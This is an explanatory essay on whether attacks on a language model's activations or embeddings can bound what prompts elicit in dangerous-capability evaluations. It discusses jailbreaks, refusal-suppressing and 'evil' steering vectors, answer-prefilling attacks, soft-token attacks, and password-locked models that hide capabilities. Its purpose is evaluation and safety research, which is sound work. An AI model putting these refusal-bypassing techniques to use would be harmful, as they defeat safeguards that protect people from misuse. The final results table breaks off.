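# Can attacks on a language model's activations bound what prompts can elicit?

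## Why prompt testing gives only a lower bound

The most capable large language models can write software, plan experiments and answer graduate-level biology questions. Some of that ability could help a person make a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers and government institutes therefore run dangerous-capability evaluations, usually before a release, to find out how much help a model could give. In most of these evaluations, a tester sends the model prompts and a grader scores the responses.

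A better prompt may exist that the tester never thinks of. Casper (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, proposed also attacking the model through small changes to its parameters or to the numbers it computes while processing text. The reasoning is that a model that withstands such attacks should withstand prompts too. If the attacks succeed, the model's score under attack might serve as a conservative upper bound on what any prompt could elicit. Whether it can depends on what exactly "upper bound" means.

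### What an evaluation measures

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces a number that should be an upper bound on the model's score on some measure of risk in actual use. The evaluator picks the measure of risk, builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous activity, gets the model to do as well as it can on the proxy, and extrapolates from that result to the dangerous activity. Elicitation is the work of getting the model to do well on the proxy, which includes bringing out abilities it doesn't normally show, for instance because its developer trained it to refuse.

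OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, gives a typical example. OpenAI wants to know whether the model could help a novice create a known biological threat, and it suspects that practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles. One of its proxies is therefore a set of 108 short-answer questions, each of which describes a published lab procedure with a mistake in it, reports the bad result and asks for the fix. Astra scored 41.36%, below OpenAI's warning threshold of 54%, which was the 80th-percentile score among 19 scientists with PhDs.

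That puts Astra below the threshold for the prompts, tools and settings that OpenAI used. *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls a capability score without those details "really just a claim about a testing configuration". OpenAI calls its evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities", since more prompting, further training, longer runs or different scaffolding (software that calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools) could bring out more. Redwood's definition requires an upper bound, which the test does not provide.

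Let s(x) be the model's score on prompt x. The worst case is the maximum of s(x) over every prompt an attacker could send, but the tester computes the maximum over only the prompts they tried. The tester's maximum cannot exceed the worst case, and nothing limits how far below it may be.

Testers cannot try every possible prompt. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024). That makes about 10^94 possible strings of twenty tokens, while the usual estimate for the number of particles in the observable universe is 10^80. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison for modern models, and real prompts can run to thousands of tokens. Testers therefore search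 by rules of thumb, and they have no natural place to stop because, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges, there will always be some way to improve a model's score.

The lower bound from prompt testing can be far below what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and 100% when given several attempts. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, good elicitation can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. These gains come from tools and repeated attempts as well as wording, but wording alone can determine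 whether a model performs well. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) presents models built to perform well only when the prompt contains a particular password.

Even the lower bound can be too high, because scores are noisy. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) found across 21 models and 16 benchmarks that a single run understates what a model can attain, but naively taking the best of many runs can overstate it. If a model guesses on 60 questions with four options each, and a tester tries 1,000 useless prompts, the best prompt will typically score about 43%, though its true accuracy is 25%. Scoring the winning prompt again on fresh questions corrects this.

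OpenAI makes one cautious correction to its scores by counting every refusal as a correct answer, and it calls the result a "conservative upper bound on performance". On 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, this raises Astra's score from 63.33% to 90.00%, past the threshold of 80%. On the 108-question test, it raises the score only from 41.36% to 45.37%, still below the threshold of 54%. But refusal is only one way a prompt can fail. A question the model got wrong still counts as wrong, though a better prompt might have elicited the right answer, and about ten more correct answers would put Astra above that threshold. For its most sensitive biology tests, OpenAI also runs a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual training to refuse. This also addresses refusals, but it does not improve the search for a good prompt.

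### From text to activations

Software first splits a prompt into tokens. The model then looks up each token's embedding in a table. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, and a given token always has the same one. In GPT-2, each embedding has 768 entries. From then on, the model works only with vectors.

Each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding plus a code for its position. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes how each layer reads from this stream and adds its output back. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions. MLP layers, which alternate with them, transform the information already at a single position. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares it to a shared memory.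 After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, chooses the next token, and repeats the process.

The vectors computed along the way are the model's activations. They exist only while the model processes a particular text. The weights, the parameters that determine what each layer does, stay the same from one prompt to the next.

An attacker can intervene at several points on this path:

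| Attack | What the attacker changes | What access it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Input attack | The text of the prompt | An ordinary account |
| Embedding attack | The vectors that enter the first layer | The model's internals |
| Activation attack at a later layer | The vectors part-way through the computation | The model's internals |
| Weight attack | The parameters, usually by brief fine-tuning (a little extra training) | The weights, or a service that fine-tunes them |

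An embedding attack is an activation attack at the earliest possible point in the model. It gives the attacker far more freedom than typing does. In GPT-2, a typed prompt can put only one of 50,257 vectors at each position, whereas an embedding attack can put any list of 768 numbers there. Weight attacks differ because fine-tuning exposes the model to new examples, which could teach it something. Che and colleagues group activation and weight attacks together as "model tampering", which is reasonable for their purposes, but a result about fine-tuning does not necessarily hold for activation attacks.

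### Two ceilings and three claims

The prompt ceiling, P, is the highest score that any prompt allowed by the threat model could obtain. The threat model is the evaluator's statement of what an attacker can do, such as how long prompts may be, how many turns a conversation may take, and which tools the language model has. The activation ceiling, A, is the highest score that any activation change in a specified set could obtain, such as the set of all changes up to a certain size at a single layer.

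An evaluator can measure only the score of the best prompt found, which is at most P, and the score of the strongest activation attack found, which is at most A. A measured value is a conservative bound if it is at least P. It is also loose if it is so far above P that we learn little from it about prompts.

A is easy to confuse with the measured attack score. There is an argument that A must be at least P, because every prompt acts on the model through the activations it produces. Even if that argument holds, the attack an evaluator ran may have scored below both A and P.

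At least three different claims can stand behind the statement that activation attacks "bound" prompts:

1. An activation attack predicts input attacks. Models that give way more to one also give way more to the other.
2. An activation attack exceeds the input attacks that somebody tried.
3. An activation attack exceeds every possible input attack, so that its score is at least P.

Prediction is judged by correlation across models, but activation attack scores can correlate perfectly with the best prompt scores and still fail as an upper bound. Suppose three models score 30%, 35% and 40% under an activation attack, and 40%, 45% and 50% under the best prompts. The activation scores rank the models correctly, but each is ten percentage points too low. An evaluator who knew the size of the gap could correct for it, but could only have learned it from prompts that someone had already found.

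Experiments can test whether an activation attack exceeds the prompt attacks somebody has tried by comparing their scores, but they can't test whether it exceeds the unforeseen attacks that worry evaluators most. Che and colleagues point out that unforeseen attacks are by definition unavailable, so they held back a set of known input attacks as stand-ins. They report predicting the success of these attacks and cautiously overestimating it as separate findings. Exceeding five known attacks is decent evidence about a sixth that resembles them, but much weaker evidence about a prompt that works in some new way.

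Only the third claim makes the attack score a conservative bound, and it concerns the highest score any prompt can reach, which nobody can compute. We can support it only with an argument that the attack can elicit whatever prompts can or, less directly, with a long record of people failing to beat the attack's score with prompts.

### An invented example

Suppose a model scores 25% on a biology test with four options per question, the same as guessing. A red team (testers acting as attackers) finds a prompt that raises the score to 38%, and the result is similar on new questions. An activation attack raises the score to 55%. The developer had decided beforehand that a score of 50% would require extra safeguards.

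Suppose P is in fact 45%. Then the red team's result is seven points too low, and 55% is a conservative upper bound, ten points too high. Because 55% is above the threshold, the developer adds safeguards against a danger that no prompt could have caused.

Now suppose P is 60%. Some undiscovered prompt does better than the activation attack, and an evaluator who reports "at most 55%" is wrong by five points. The developer would still make the right decision if the line were at 50%, but at 57% it would wrongly release the model without the extra safeguards. The bound is wrong because either the search for an activation attack stopped too early or the permitted set was too narrow to include what the best prompt does to the model.

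The evaluator sees 25%, 38% and 55% in both cases, so they cannot tell which case is real from the activation attack's 17-point lead over the best known prompt. A stronger attack would not necessarily help. A score of 98% would be a conservative bound for almost any P, but it would be as consistent with a P of 40% as with a P of 95%. An attacker with enough freedom to change activations might push the model towards the correct letter on each question, producing a high score in a subject the model has no knowledge of. The 55% is still useful because, if the attack did not supply the answers itself, the model has more knowledge than the red team's 38% suggests, and the red team should keep looking for better prompts.

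### Testing beyond the expected load

The argument for using such attacks anyway comes from safety engineering. Engineers do not know the heaviest load a floor will ever carry, so they design it to hold several times the load expected at full occupancy. Casper uses a factor of five as an example. The margin allows for overcrowding, weak materials and calculation errors. Che and colleagues argue that language models should likewise be tested under stresses at least as extreme as those they will face in use.

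An activation attack measures a direct risk for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can tamper with it. Customers of a closed model can only send and receive text, so there the attack serves to test the model under more pressure than users are expected to apply. This gives the evaluator a safety margin, which is useful because testing lasts weeks, while the model may stay in use for months or years. Redwood Research suggests judging a red team against the people it stands in for. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, but not the whole community of users who keep publishing new techniques. Redwood therefore recommends repeating the evaluation as techniques improve, and the margin covers the time between repeats.

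A floor that holds five tonnes will hold one, because the test load and the expected load are the same kind of force. Activation attacks and prompts affect a model in different ways, so a model might withstand every change that a tester makes to its activations and still fail on a prompt that no tester thought of. Activation attacks provide a similar safety margin only if the permitted changes include the effects of the prompts an attacker could send, and if the search among those changes is good enough to find the worst of them.

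## The argument that activation attacks contain prompt attacks

Researchers first proposed activation attacks to train safe models, and only later to test for dangerous abilities. In both cases, the problem is that a model may behave well on every input anyone tries but badly on one nobody has thought of.

### From inputs to descriptions of inputs

One remedy is to build an adversary, a second model that searches for inputs that make the first misbehave, and to penalise the first model for whatever the adversary finds. The adversary can fail even when a bad input exists. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, discusses an example from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A model behaves badly only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. Nobody knew those factors, so no adversary could write the input. If somebody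 later published them, the model could check them with one multiplication and misbehave.

Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe a bad input instead of writing it. Such a description, called a pseudo-input, could be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then judges whether the model would misbehave on an input that fits the description. Christiano set two requirements. The adversary should easily find a bad pseudo-input if there is one, which favours allowing many kinds of description. But a good model should also be able to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, which favours allowing few. Even a good model would fail on "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone", so Christiano's version rules out such descriptions.

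Hubinger preferred to weight descriptions rather than ban them. The weighted risk is the chance that an input fitting the description appears in use, multiplied by the chance that the model misbehaves on it. If there is a 1% chance that the factors of RSA-2048 appear, and the model is certain to misbehave when they do, the risk is 1%. A description that fits almost no real input adds almost no risk, however badly the model would behave.

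Pseudo-inputs still require an overseer that can predict what a model would do with an input nobody can write. *Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) proposed changing the model's activations instead and observing its behavior. An attacker called the Surgeon edits the activations of a model called the Agent while the Agent processes an ordinary input. In the RSA-2048 case, the Surgeon only needs to find where the middle of the network represents "factors found" and switch that representation on, which it can do without knowing the factors.

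In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tried training models against attacks on their activations, and suggested that the same attacks might also help to evaluate a model's hidden capabilities. They call these attacks "a relaxation of input space attacks". In mathematics, a relaxation replaces a hard search with a search over a larger set that includes all the original options. Suppose we want the highest value of 10 − (x − 2.5)² when x must be a whole number. The answer is 9.75, at 2 or 3. If x may be any number, the highest value is 10, at 2.5. The relaxed answer can't be lower than the original one, because 2 and 3 are still allowed. But a poor search of the relaxed problem that stopped at x = 1 would give 7.75, which is lower than the original answer.

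### Containment at the first layer

For embedding attacks, the relaxation argument is a short proof. Consider all prompts of n tokens. Let e(x) be the list of n embeddings that the model looks up for prompt x, and let S(v) be the score when a list of vectors v enters the first layer.

1. The model processes prompt x only through its embeddings, so the score on x is S(e(x)).
2. An unrestricted embedding attack can use any list of n vectors, and e(x) is one of them.
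3. When the attack uses e(x), every later step of the computation is the same as for the typed prompt, so the score is the same too.
4. The attack can therefore match the score of every prompt of length n, including the best one.

In symbols, A = max S(v) ≥ max S(e(x)) = P, where the first maximum is over all lists of n vectors and the second is over all prompts of n tokens. The inequality also holds if the attacker starts from a harmless prompt b and adds vectors to its embeddings, because adding e(x) − e(b) gives the embeddings of x. It holds for long answers too, because setting v = e(x) produces the same states as x in every layer, and each generated token attends to those states.

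The proof covers only prompts with as many tokens as the attack has positions, so a search over twenty positions doesn't bound what a prompt of a thousand tokens can elicit. In GPT-2, a thousand positions would mean searching over 768,000 numbers. An evaluator whose threat model allows prompts of different lengths has to repeat the search for each length.

In a conversation, a user can adapt each message to the model's earlier replies. An activation attack that changes only the first message therefore leaves out prompt attacks that depend on a later message. To include them, the attacker must also be free to choose new vectors for each user message after seeing the preceding reply. The same applies to any web page or tool output that the threat model lets an attacker control.

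### Containment at a middle layer

Embedding attacks include every prompt, but they are harder for the Surgeon than the attack Jermyn had in mind. In the RSA-2048 case, an attacker at the first layer still has to find vectors that cause the later layers to represent the factors as present. To set that representation directly, the attacker has to change activations in the middle of the network, where the containment argument is weaker.

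In a model with 24 layers, a tester could attack the output of layer 12 by running a harmless prompt b and replacing its states at every prompt position with those that some successful prompt x would have produced there. Layers 13 to 24 depend only on the output of layer 12, so the model gives the next token the same probabilities as it would after x. If the test asks for a single letter, that token is the whole answer, so A is at least P at this layer too.

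The argument fails when the answer is longer than one token. The first generated token becomes a new position in the text, which the model processes starting from layer 1. In layers 1 to 12, attention at this position reads b's states from the prompt, because the attack changed nothing before the output of layer 12. In layers 13 to 24, it reads x's states. The model therefore computes the second token from a mixture of the two prompts' states, and that token may differ from the one x would have produced.

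Suppose the model is password-locked, and layer 5 checks for the password each time the model generates a token. Prompt x contains the password and prompt b does not. The attack makes the model generate the first token as if b contained the password. At the next token, layer 5 checks again and detects no password, so the model may return to its poor performance. Some other change at layer 12 might unlock the whole answer, but the proof no longer guarantees that such a change exists.

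A formula in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025) has the same structure. At each step, it computes the layers below the attack from the original prompt and the tokens generated so far, then adds the perturbation at the prompt positions. This matters if the attack is on a later layer, but it causes no problem in the main experiments, which attack the embeddings, because a token's embedding does not depend on the tokens around it.

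The tester can restore containment by also changing the layer-12 state of every generated token, with a separate change for each, so that every state can be set to whatever x would have produced. Overwriting the prompt's states in the lower layers also works. Adding a fixed steering vector at every position does not work, because the required change depends on the text so far. But changing generated positions freely also gives the attacker a new chance at every step of the answer to push the model towards a chosen word.

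In capability tests, the proof that activation attacks contain prompt attacks can therefore apply to a middle-layer attack on prompt positions alone if the test is a multiple-choice exam, but not if the task asks for a full laboratory protocol.

### What a size limit can exclude

Unlimited attacks are too powerful to be informative, so researchers restrict them. Jermyn suggested keeping the Surgeon away from the last few layers, letting it edit perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each edit. Casper and colleagues cap the norm of the perturbation, a measure of its overall size. They also clip the result to the range of values that the model's activations take on the current batch of ordinary inputs, to keep attacks out of irrelevant regions. Any of these limits can exclude a state that a successful prompt produces.

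An invented model illustrates the problem. Its state has only two numbers, (u, v), and its score is 30 + 8v per cent. A harmless prompt produces the state (0, 0) and scores 30%. The best prompt the red team knows produces (1, 1) and scores 38%. An undiscovered prompt produces (3, 4) and scores 62%, which is P. By Pythagoras, that state is 5 units from the harmless one.

| Limit on the attack, starting from (0, 0) | Is (3, 4) permitted? | Best permitted v | A |
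|---|---|---|---|
| Clip u and v to between 0 and 1 | No | 1 | 38% |
| Distance of at most 2 | No | 2 | 46% |
| Distance of at most 4.5 | No | 4.5 | 66% |
| Distance of at most 5 | Yes | 5 | 70% |

With a limit of 2, A is 16 points below P, even though the attack beats the best known prompt by eight points. A better search would not help, because 46% is the true maximum within the limit. With a limit of 4.5, A is above P, although the undiscovered prompt's state is still out of range. So an attack can exceed every prompt without having all their states in range, but then the tester has no proof that A is at least P and depends on the attack finding another state within the limit that is at least as effective.

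A commenter on Jermyn's post described how this could happen in a real network. The model might represent "factors found" as one activation that is normally tiny and becomes very large when the factors appear. A Surgeon restricted to small edits can't make that jump. It would have to find small changes to the many activations that feed into the large one, and that might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter proposed limiting the total change instead, so that the Surgeon could make one large edit or many small ones. That would help when the signal is a single activation, but the limit needed depends on how change is measured. Moving from (0, 0) to (3, 4) requires a limit of 4 if the limit applies to each number separately, 5 if it applies to straight-line distance, and 7 if it applies to the sum of the changes.

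At the first layer, a tester can calculate a limit large enough to include every prompt of a given length. The embedding table is finite, so the tester can find the greatest distance between any two entries and use it as the limit at each position. Later layers have no such table, because a state there depends on all the text before it. The tester can measure how far known jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals) move the activations, but an unknown jailbreak may move them further.

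Another suggestion in the same discussion was to derive the cap from the model's weights. In a network with N neurons per layer and d layers, where the inputs and weights are around 1, activations could grow to roughly N^d in the worst case. For a thousand neurons and ten layers, that is 10^30. A cap that large would allow everything a prompt can do, but also almost everything a prompt can't do. The discussion went on to tighter estimates, but Casper and colleagues still found it difficult to interpret the size of a perturbation or choose it in a principled way. Their results also depended on which layer they attacked.

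### The search has to come close to A

Even if the permitted set is right, the search may stop short of both A and P. Activations are easier to search than text because they vary continuously. A computer can calculate which small change would most improve the attack, make it and repeat. This often works well, but the search can get stuck at a point where no small change helps, even though a distant point would do far better. The search also usually optimizes a stand-in for the score. For example, Fort runs up to 300 steps that raise the probability of a chosen text. If a tester chooses a poor target text, the search may find an attack that produces it and still miss what the model can do.

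Some relaxations give a guaranteed upper bound. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) presents one for neural networks with a single hidden layer. It replaces the search for the worst input with a problem that a computer can solve efficiently, and the solution gives an upper bound on what any attack within the allowed perturbations can achieve. Exact methods available at the time took up to several hours or longer per example, even for networks with a few hundred hidden units. An activation attack on a language model relaxes the set of inputs but leaves the rest of the network as complicated as before. The relaxed problem, like the original, has no efficient solution, so the tester gets a lower bound on A instead of a guaranteed upper bound.

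### When the attacker supplies the answer

A very strong attack fails in the opposite way. In Jermyn's example, a model should never output the word "kill", but a Surgeon with access to the final layer can always push any model's activations towards that word. The same kind of push, towards the correct letter, can make a near-perfect score on a multiple-choice test uninformative.

Prompts can supply answers too. "The answer is C" would raise any model's score, so P only makes sense if the threat model excludes prompts containing answers that the attacker is supposed to need help with. A tester can enforce this by reading the prompt, but can't tell from the several thousand numbers in an activation attack whether they elicit knowledge the model already has or supply the answer.

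Fort measured how much of a model's output an attacker can control this way, using eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In each trial, Fort picked one random string of tokens as the prompt and another as the target, then searched for a perturbation to the embeddings of the first few prompt tokens that would make the model output the target exactly. Fort lengthened the target until the model got only half of the target's tokens right, and took that length as the most the attacker could control.

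The length of output an attacker could control grew roughly in proportion to the number of positions attacked. In Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, changing the activations at one position controlled about 124 tokens of output, at two positions 262, at four 511 and at eight 910. Fort's formula for the maximum length is t = κfa/n, where a is the number of positions attacked, f is the fraction of each vector that the attacker may change, n is the number of different prompts that one perturbation must work on at once, and κ is a constant that depends on the model.

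The attack weakened slowly as more tokens separated it from the output. In the smaller Pythia-70M, up to 100 random tokens in between made no visible difference. With 2,000 tokens in between, attacking one position still controlled about eight tokens of output, down from 24. An attacker could therefore place the perturbation before a long exam question and still influence the answer.

For comparison, Fort also attacked Pythia-70M by replacing tokens, trying every token in the vocabulary at one position before moving to the next:

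| Pythia-70M | Token replacement | Activation attack |
|---|---|---|
| Choice at each position | One of 50,304 tokens, about 15.6 bits | 512 numbers of 16 bits, or 8,192 bits |
| Output tokens controlled per position | 0.12 | 24.2 |
| Input bits per bit of output controlled | 8.3 | 21.7 |

The activation attack was about 200 times as powerful per position as the token attack, mostly because it had 525 times as many bits to set (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice). Per bit, the token attack was 2.6 times as efficient, which Fort attributes to the model having learned from tokens rather than arbitrary vectors.

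The 2.6 is a rough estimate. The token search fixed one position at a time and may have missed better combinations, so tokens could be even more efficient than it found. But much of the precision in each 16-bit number may have no effect on the model, as Fort suspects. If only six of the sixteen bits mattered, the activation figure would fall to about 8 and the gap would disappear. The activation figure also varied more than the paper's summary of 16 to 25 suggests. It was 15 to 25 in the Pythia models but 49 in Microsoft's Phi-1.

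These targets were random, so all of the information about them came from the attacker and none from the model. The law therefore measures how loose an activation bound can be, but gives little evidence of how well activation attacks bring out abilities that a model already has. The attacks also had no size limit. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023), an earlier version of the work, left size limits to future research and reported that attacks beyond the first layer worked equally well.

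### Universal perturbations and held-out questions

One way to stop the attacker from supplying answers is to require a universal perturbation, a single change that the tester applies to every question. The attacker then cannot push the model towards "C" on one question and "A" on the next by switching perturbations.

Fort's results show that this is not enough. When one perturbation at a single position of Pythia-1.4B had to produce a different target for each of several prompts, the controllable length per prompt fell from 124 tokens with one prompt to 71 with two, 34 with four and 17 with eight. But the total across all eight prompts was about 134 tokens (the 17 is rounded), slightly more than with one prompt, so the attacker's capacity was spread over more prompts without shrinking.

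That capacity is large compared with the information in an exam's answers. Fort's overall estimate for Pythia-1.4B is that one position controls about 128 tokens, or 2,000 bits. The answer to a four-option question takes two bits, so the answers to a 60-question test take 120 bits. If the law held for that many prompts at once, a single position could store the answers to about 1,000 questions. This is an extrapolation, since Fort tested no more than eight prompts, but it leaves little reason to trust a universal perturbation fitted to the test itself.

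Held-out questions deal with this much better. The tester fits the perturbation on one set of questions and scores the perturbed model on a separate set, so memorised answers to the first set don't help. If the model lacks the knowledge, its score on the new questions should stay near 25%. If it has the knowledge but withholds it, a perturbation that unlocks it for the first set may also unlock it for the second.

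Some information can still leak across the split, because two questions may depend on the same fact, or C may be the right answer more often than the other letters. By Fort's measure, a perturbation at one position can hold a short paragraph of hints, and one across a hundred positions can hold much more. A careful tester would shuffle the options, keep related questions on the same side of the split, and run the same procedure on a similar model that never learned the subject. If that model's score also rises, the perturbation is supplying some of the knowledge.

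These precautions make the score more meaningful, but they also weaken the claim that it exceeds P. Real users can write a different prompt for each question. Suppose a test has two questions, and one prompt elicits the right answer only to the first while another elicits it only to the second. A user who tailors the prompts scores 100%, but using either prompt on both questions scores 50%. The best universal embedding attack is guaranteed to score at least 50%, but it may not reach 100%. Also, the perturbation that does best on the practice questions may not do best on the test.

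Whether the universal change covers typed prompts also depends on where the tester applies it. Free embeddings placed before the question can match any fixed introduction of the same length that a user could type, and they leave the question itself as written. A steering vector added to the question's own tokens at a middle layer is not guaranteed to match a typed introduction, because it changes those tokens' states in the same way for every question, while the effect of a typed introduction varies with the question.

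To cover prompts tailored to each question, the tester could use a small program that reads the question, but not the answer, and chooses a perturbation for it. Jermyn wanted the Surgeon to be much simpler than the Agent so that people could be sure what it was doing. In a capability test, the program should also be simple because one able to answer biology questions could pass the answers to the model, and the tester would mistake the program's ability for the model's.

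## Which internal states prompts can reach

An activation attack that can produce every behaviour prompts can elicit may also produce many that no prompt can. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, 2026) extended an earlier result about how prompts map to activations to prove that steering almost always puts a model into internal states that no prompt produces. They warn against treating successful steering as evidence that users could get the same behaviour by prompting.

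### Every prompt has its own state

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely give different activations, even if we compare only the last token's vectors. "Almost surely" means that exceptions exist, but a random choice has zero probability of hitting one, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly 0.5.

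The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Take two prompts, s and s′. Let h(θ) be the squared distance between their last-token vectors when the model's weights are θ. The prompts collide if h(θ) = 0.
2. The model consists of additions, multiplications, exponentials and other smooth operations. This makes h a real-analytic function, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume. For example, sin x is zero only at isolated points.
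3. h is not zero everywhere, because some weights separate the two prompts. One attention head could, for instance, copy information from the first token at which they differ.
4. Training starts from random weights, which have no chance of landing in a set without volume. Gradient descent cannot squeeze a region that has volume into one that has none, so the trained weights avoid collisions too.
5. Only finitely many prompts fit in the context window (the longest text the model can process), so there are finitely many pairs to worry about. Together, their collision sets still have no volume.

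Step 2 depends on smoothness, so it would fail for a network built from the function max(0, x), which is zero for every negative x. An engineer could also force a collision by giving two tokens the same embedding.

Nikolaou and colleagues then looked for collisions in real models, counting two vectors as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.129 apart halfway through the model. They also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions.

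The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no collisions in Llama-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a small number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

If every prompt has its own activations, we should be able to recover a prompt from its activations. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SipIt. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SipIt can try tokens at the first position until one produces the observed state, keep that token, and move on to the next position. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small's activations, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

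### Why steering misses every prompt

A state is reachable if some prompt produces it. A model with a limited context window accepts only finitely many prompts, so it has finitely many reachable states. Even with no limit on length, prompts would be countable, meaning they could all be put in a numbered list. A countable set of points has no volume in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so almost all of the space is unreachable. Mishra and colleagues call these states "holes".

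Steering adds a vector v to the states that a prompt b produces at every token position, including those in the answer. Another prompt x reproduces the result only if its states equal the steered ones. Mishra and colleagues proved that, in three cases, these states almost surely differ.

The result is intuitive if v is random, because a random shift has no chance of moving a point in a continuous space exactly onto one of a countable list of points.

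The argument also holds when testers calculate v from the model itself, as they do in practice. A difference-of-means vector, for example, is the average activation on prompts that show some property, such as harmfulness, minus the average on prompts that don't. This v depends on the same weights as the states it shifts, but it is a combination of real-analytic functions, so the distance between the steered state and x's state is real-analytic too. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which that distance is not zero, which shows that the two states don't always coincide, and the rest of the argument follows as before.

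The construction assumes that the prompts in each set vary in length and do not all have the same token at any position. Chat models usually wrap every prompt in the same opening and closing markers, which breaks this assumption as stated. The theorem probably still holds, since markers shared by both sets tend to cancel when one set's average is subtracted from the other's.

An attacker could also set v to the difference between two prompts' states at one position, so that steering one prompt produces the other's state there. But steering adds the same v at the next position, where the two prompts' states almost surely differ by something other than v, so the steered state no longer matches the other prompt's.

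All of this is consistent with the proof that an unrestricted embedding attack can reproduce every prompt. The attack can add a different vector at each position, so it can match a real prompt's embeddings exactly. But real prompts are isolated points in a continuous space, so the search will almost never land on one unless the attacker aims for it.

### Looking for a prompt that matches

Mishra and colleagues tested the theory on three small chat models: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They used one steering vector that suppresses refusal and another that gives the model an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each.

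SipIt recovered the original prompts from the models' natural activations. On steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. This check is exhaustive for prompts that start at the same position, because the first position's state depends on only one token and SipIt can try every token in the vocabulary.

The researchers then made SipIt choose the nearest token at each position, even though none matched. This usually recovered the original prompt exactly, and the model gave its unsteered response to the reconstructed prompt. Increasing the steering strength did not bring the states closer to those of some other prompt.

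Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SipIt still recovers the prompt if the disturbance at each position is less than half the smallest distance between two candidate tokens' states. It can also recover the prompt after larger disturbances if they point in an unrelated direction. Suppose the states for two tokens are 3 units apart, and steering moves the true token's state 4 units at right angles to the line between them. The steered state is 4 units from the true token's original state and 5 from the other token's, so the true token is still the nearest. The nearest token therefore shows which text the model read, but little about how the model will behave.

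SipIt assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original. To test longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues put 1 to 64 examples before each harmful request. Each example contained another harmful request and a steered model's answer to it. With enough examples, a model may follow the pattern and stop refusing. If the examples stop it from refusing in the same way that steering does, its activations on the request and the answer should move towards the steered ones.

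In Llama-3.2-1B, the natural activations were closest to the steered ones when there were no examples. The distance grew as examples were added, even though the attack succeeded more often with 32 or 64. In Qwen and Gemma, the distance rose only slightly and success followed a different pattern, but no set of examples brought the natural activations close to matching the steered ones.

Two details weaken this experiment as evidence about mechanisms. Adding 64 examples changes a model's activations in many ways unrelated to refusal, and the total distance includes all of them. The researchers also counted a response as a success if it contained no common refusal phrases. In one of their samples, the model answers a request for a hacking program by offering a "social media program to promote a secure network", which counts as a success even though it gives the user no help with hacking.

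They also tried an automatic prompt optimiser and an attack that optimises "soft tokens", free embeddings placed before the prompt. Neither reproduced the steered answers. The soft-token attack is an embedding attack, which the theorem does not cover. Its failure shows that a search can do badly even when the set it searches is very large.

### Loose bounds and low bounds

A score obtained from unreachable states can be higher or lower than the prompt ceiling, P. In the invented model from earlier, the state is a pair of numbers (u, v) and the score is 30 + 8v per cent. The best prompt produces (3, 4), so P is 62%. Suppose one steering attack moves the model to (0.5, 6), a weaker one moves it to (0.5, 2), and no prompt produces either state. The stronger attack scores 78%, a conservative but loose bound on P, while the weaker one scores 46%, 16 points below P.

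Unreachable states are therefore a reason to suspect that a bound is loose, because the attack may use abilities or cause malfunctions that no prompt can trigger. They don't suggest that the bound is too low, since evidence of that would require a prompt that scores higher than the attack.

The theorems imply that steering one prompt's activations almost surely cannot reach a state that any other prompt produces. The case for steering as a bound therefore has to rest on measured scores, not on the argument that steering must do at least as well as prompts because it can reach every state they can.

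Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a simple input attack on 572 harmful requests. The input attack manipulates the start of the model's answer so that the model tends to continue as though it had already agreed to help. The last model in the table is a version of Llama-3-8B after latent adversarial training (LAT).

| Model | No attack | Input attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.559 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
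| Gemma-3-270M | 0.498 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.477 | 0.774 | 1.000 |
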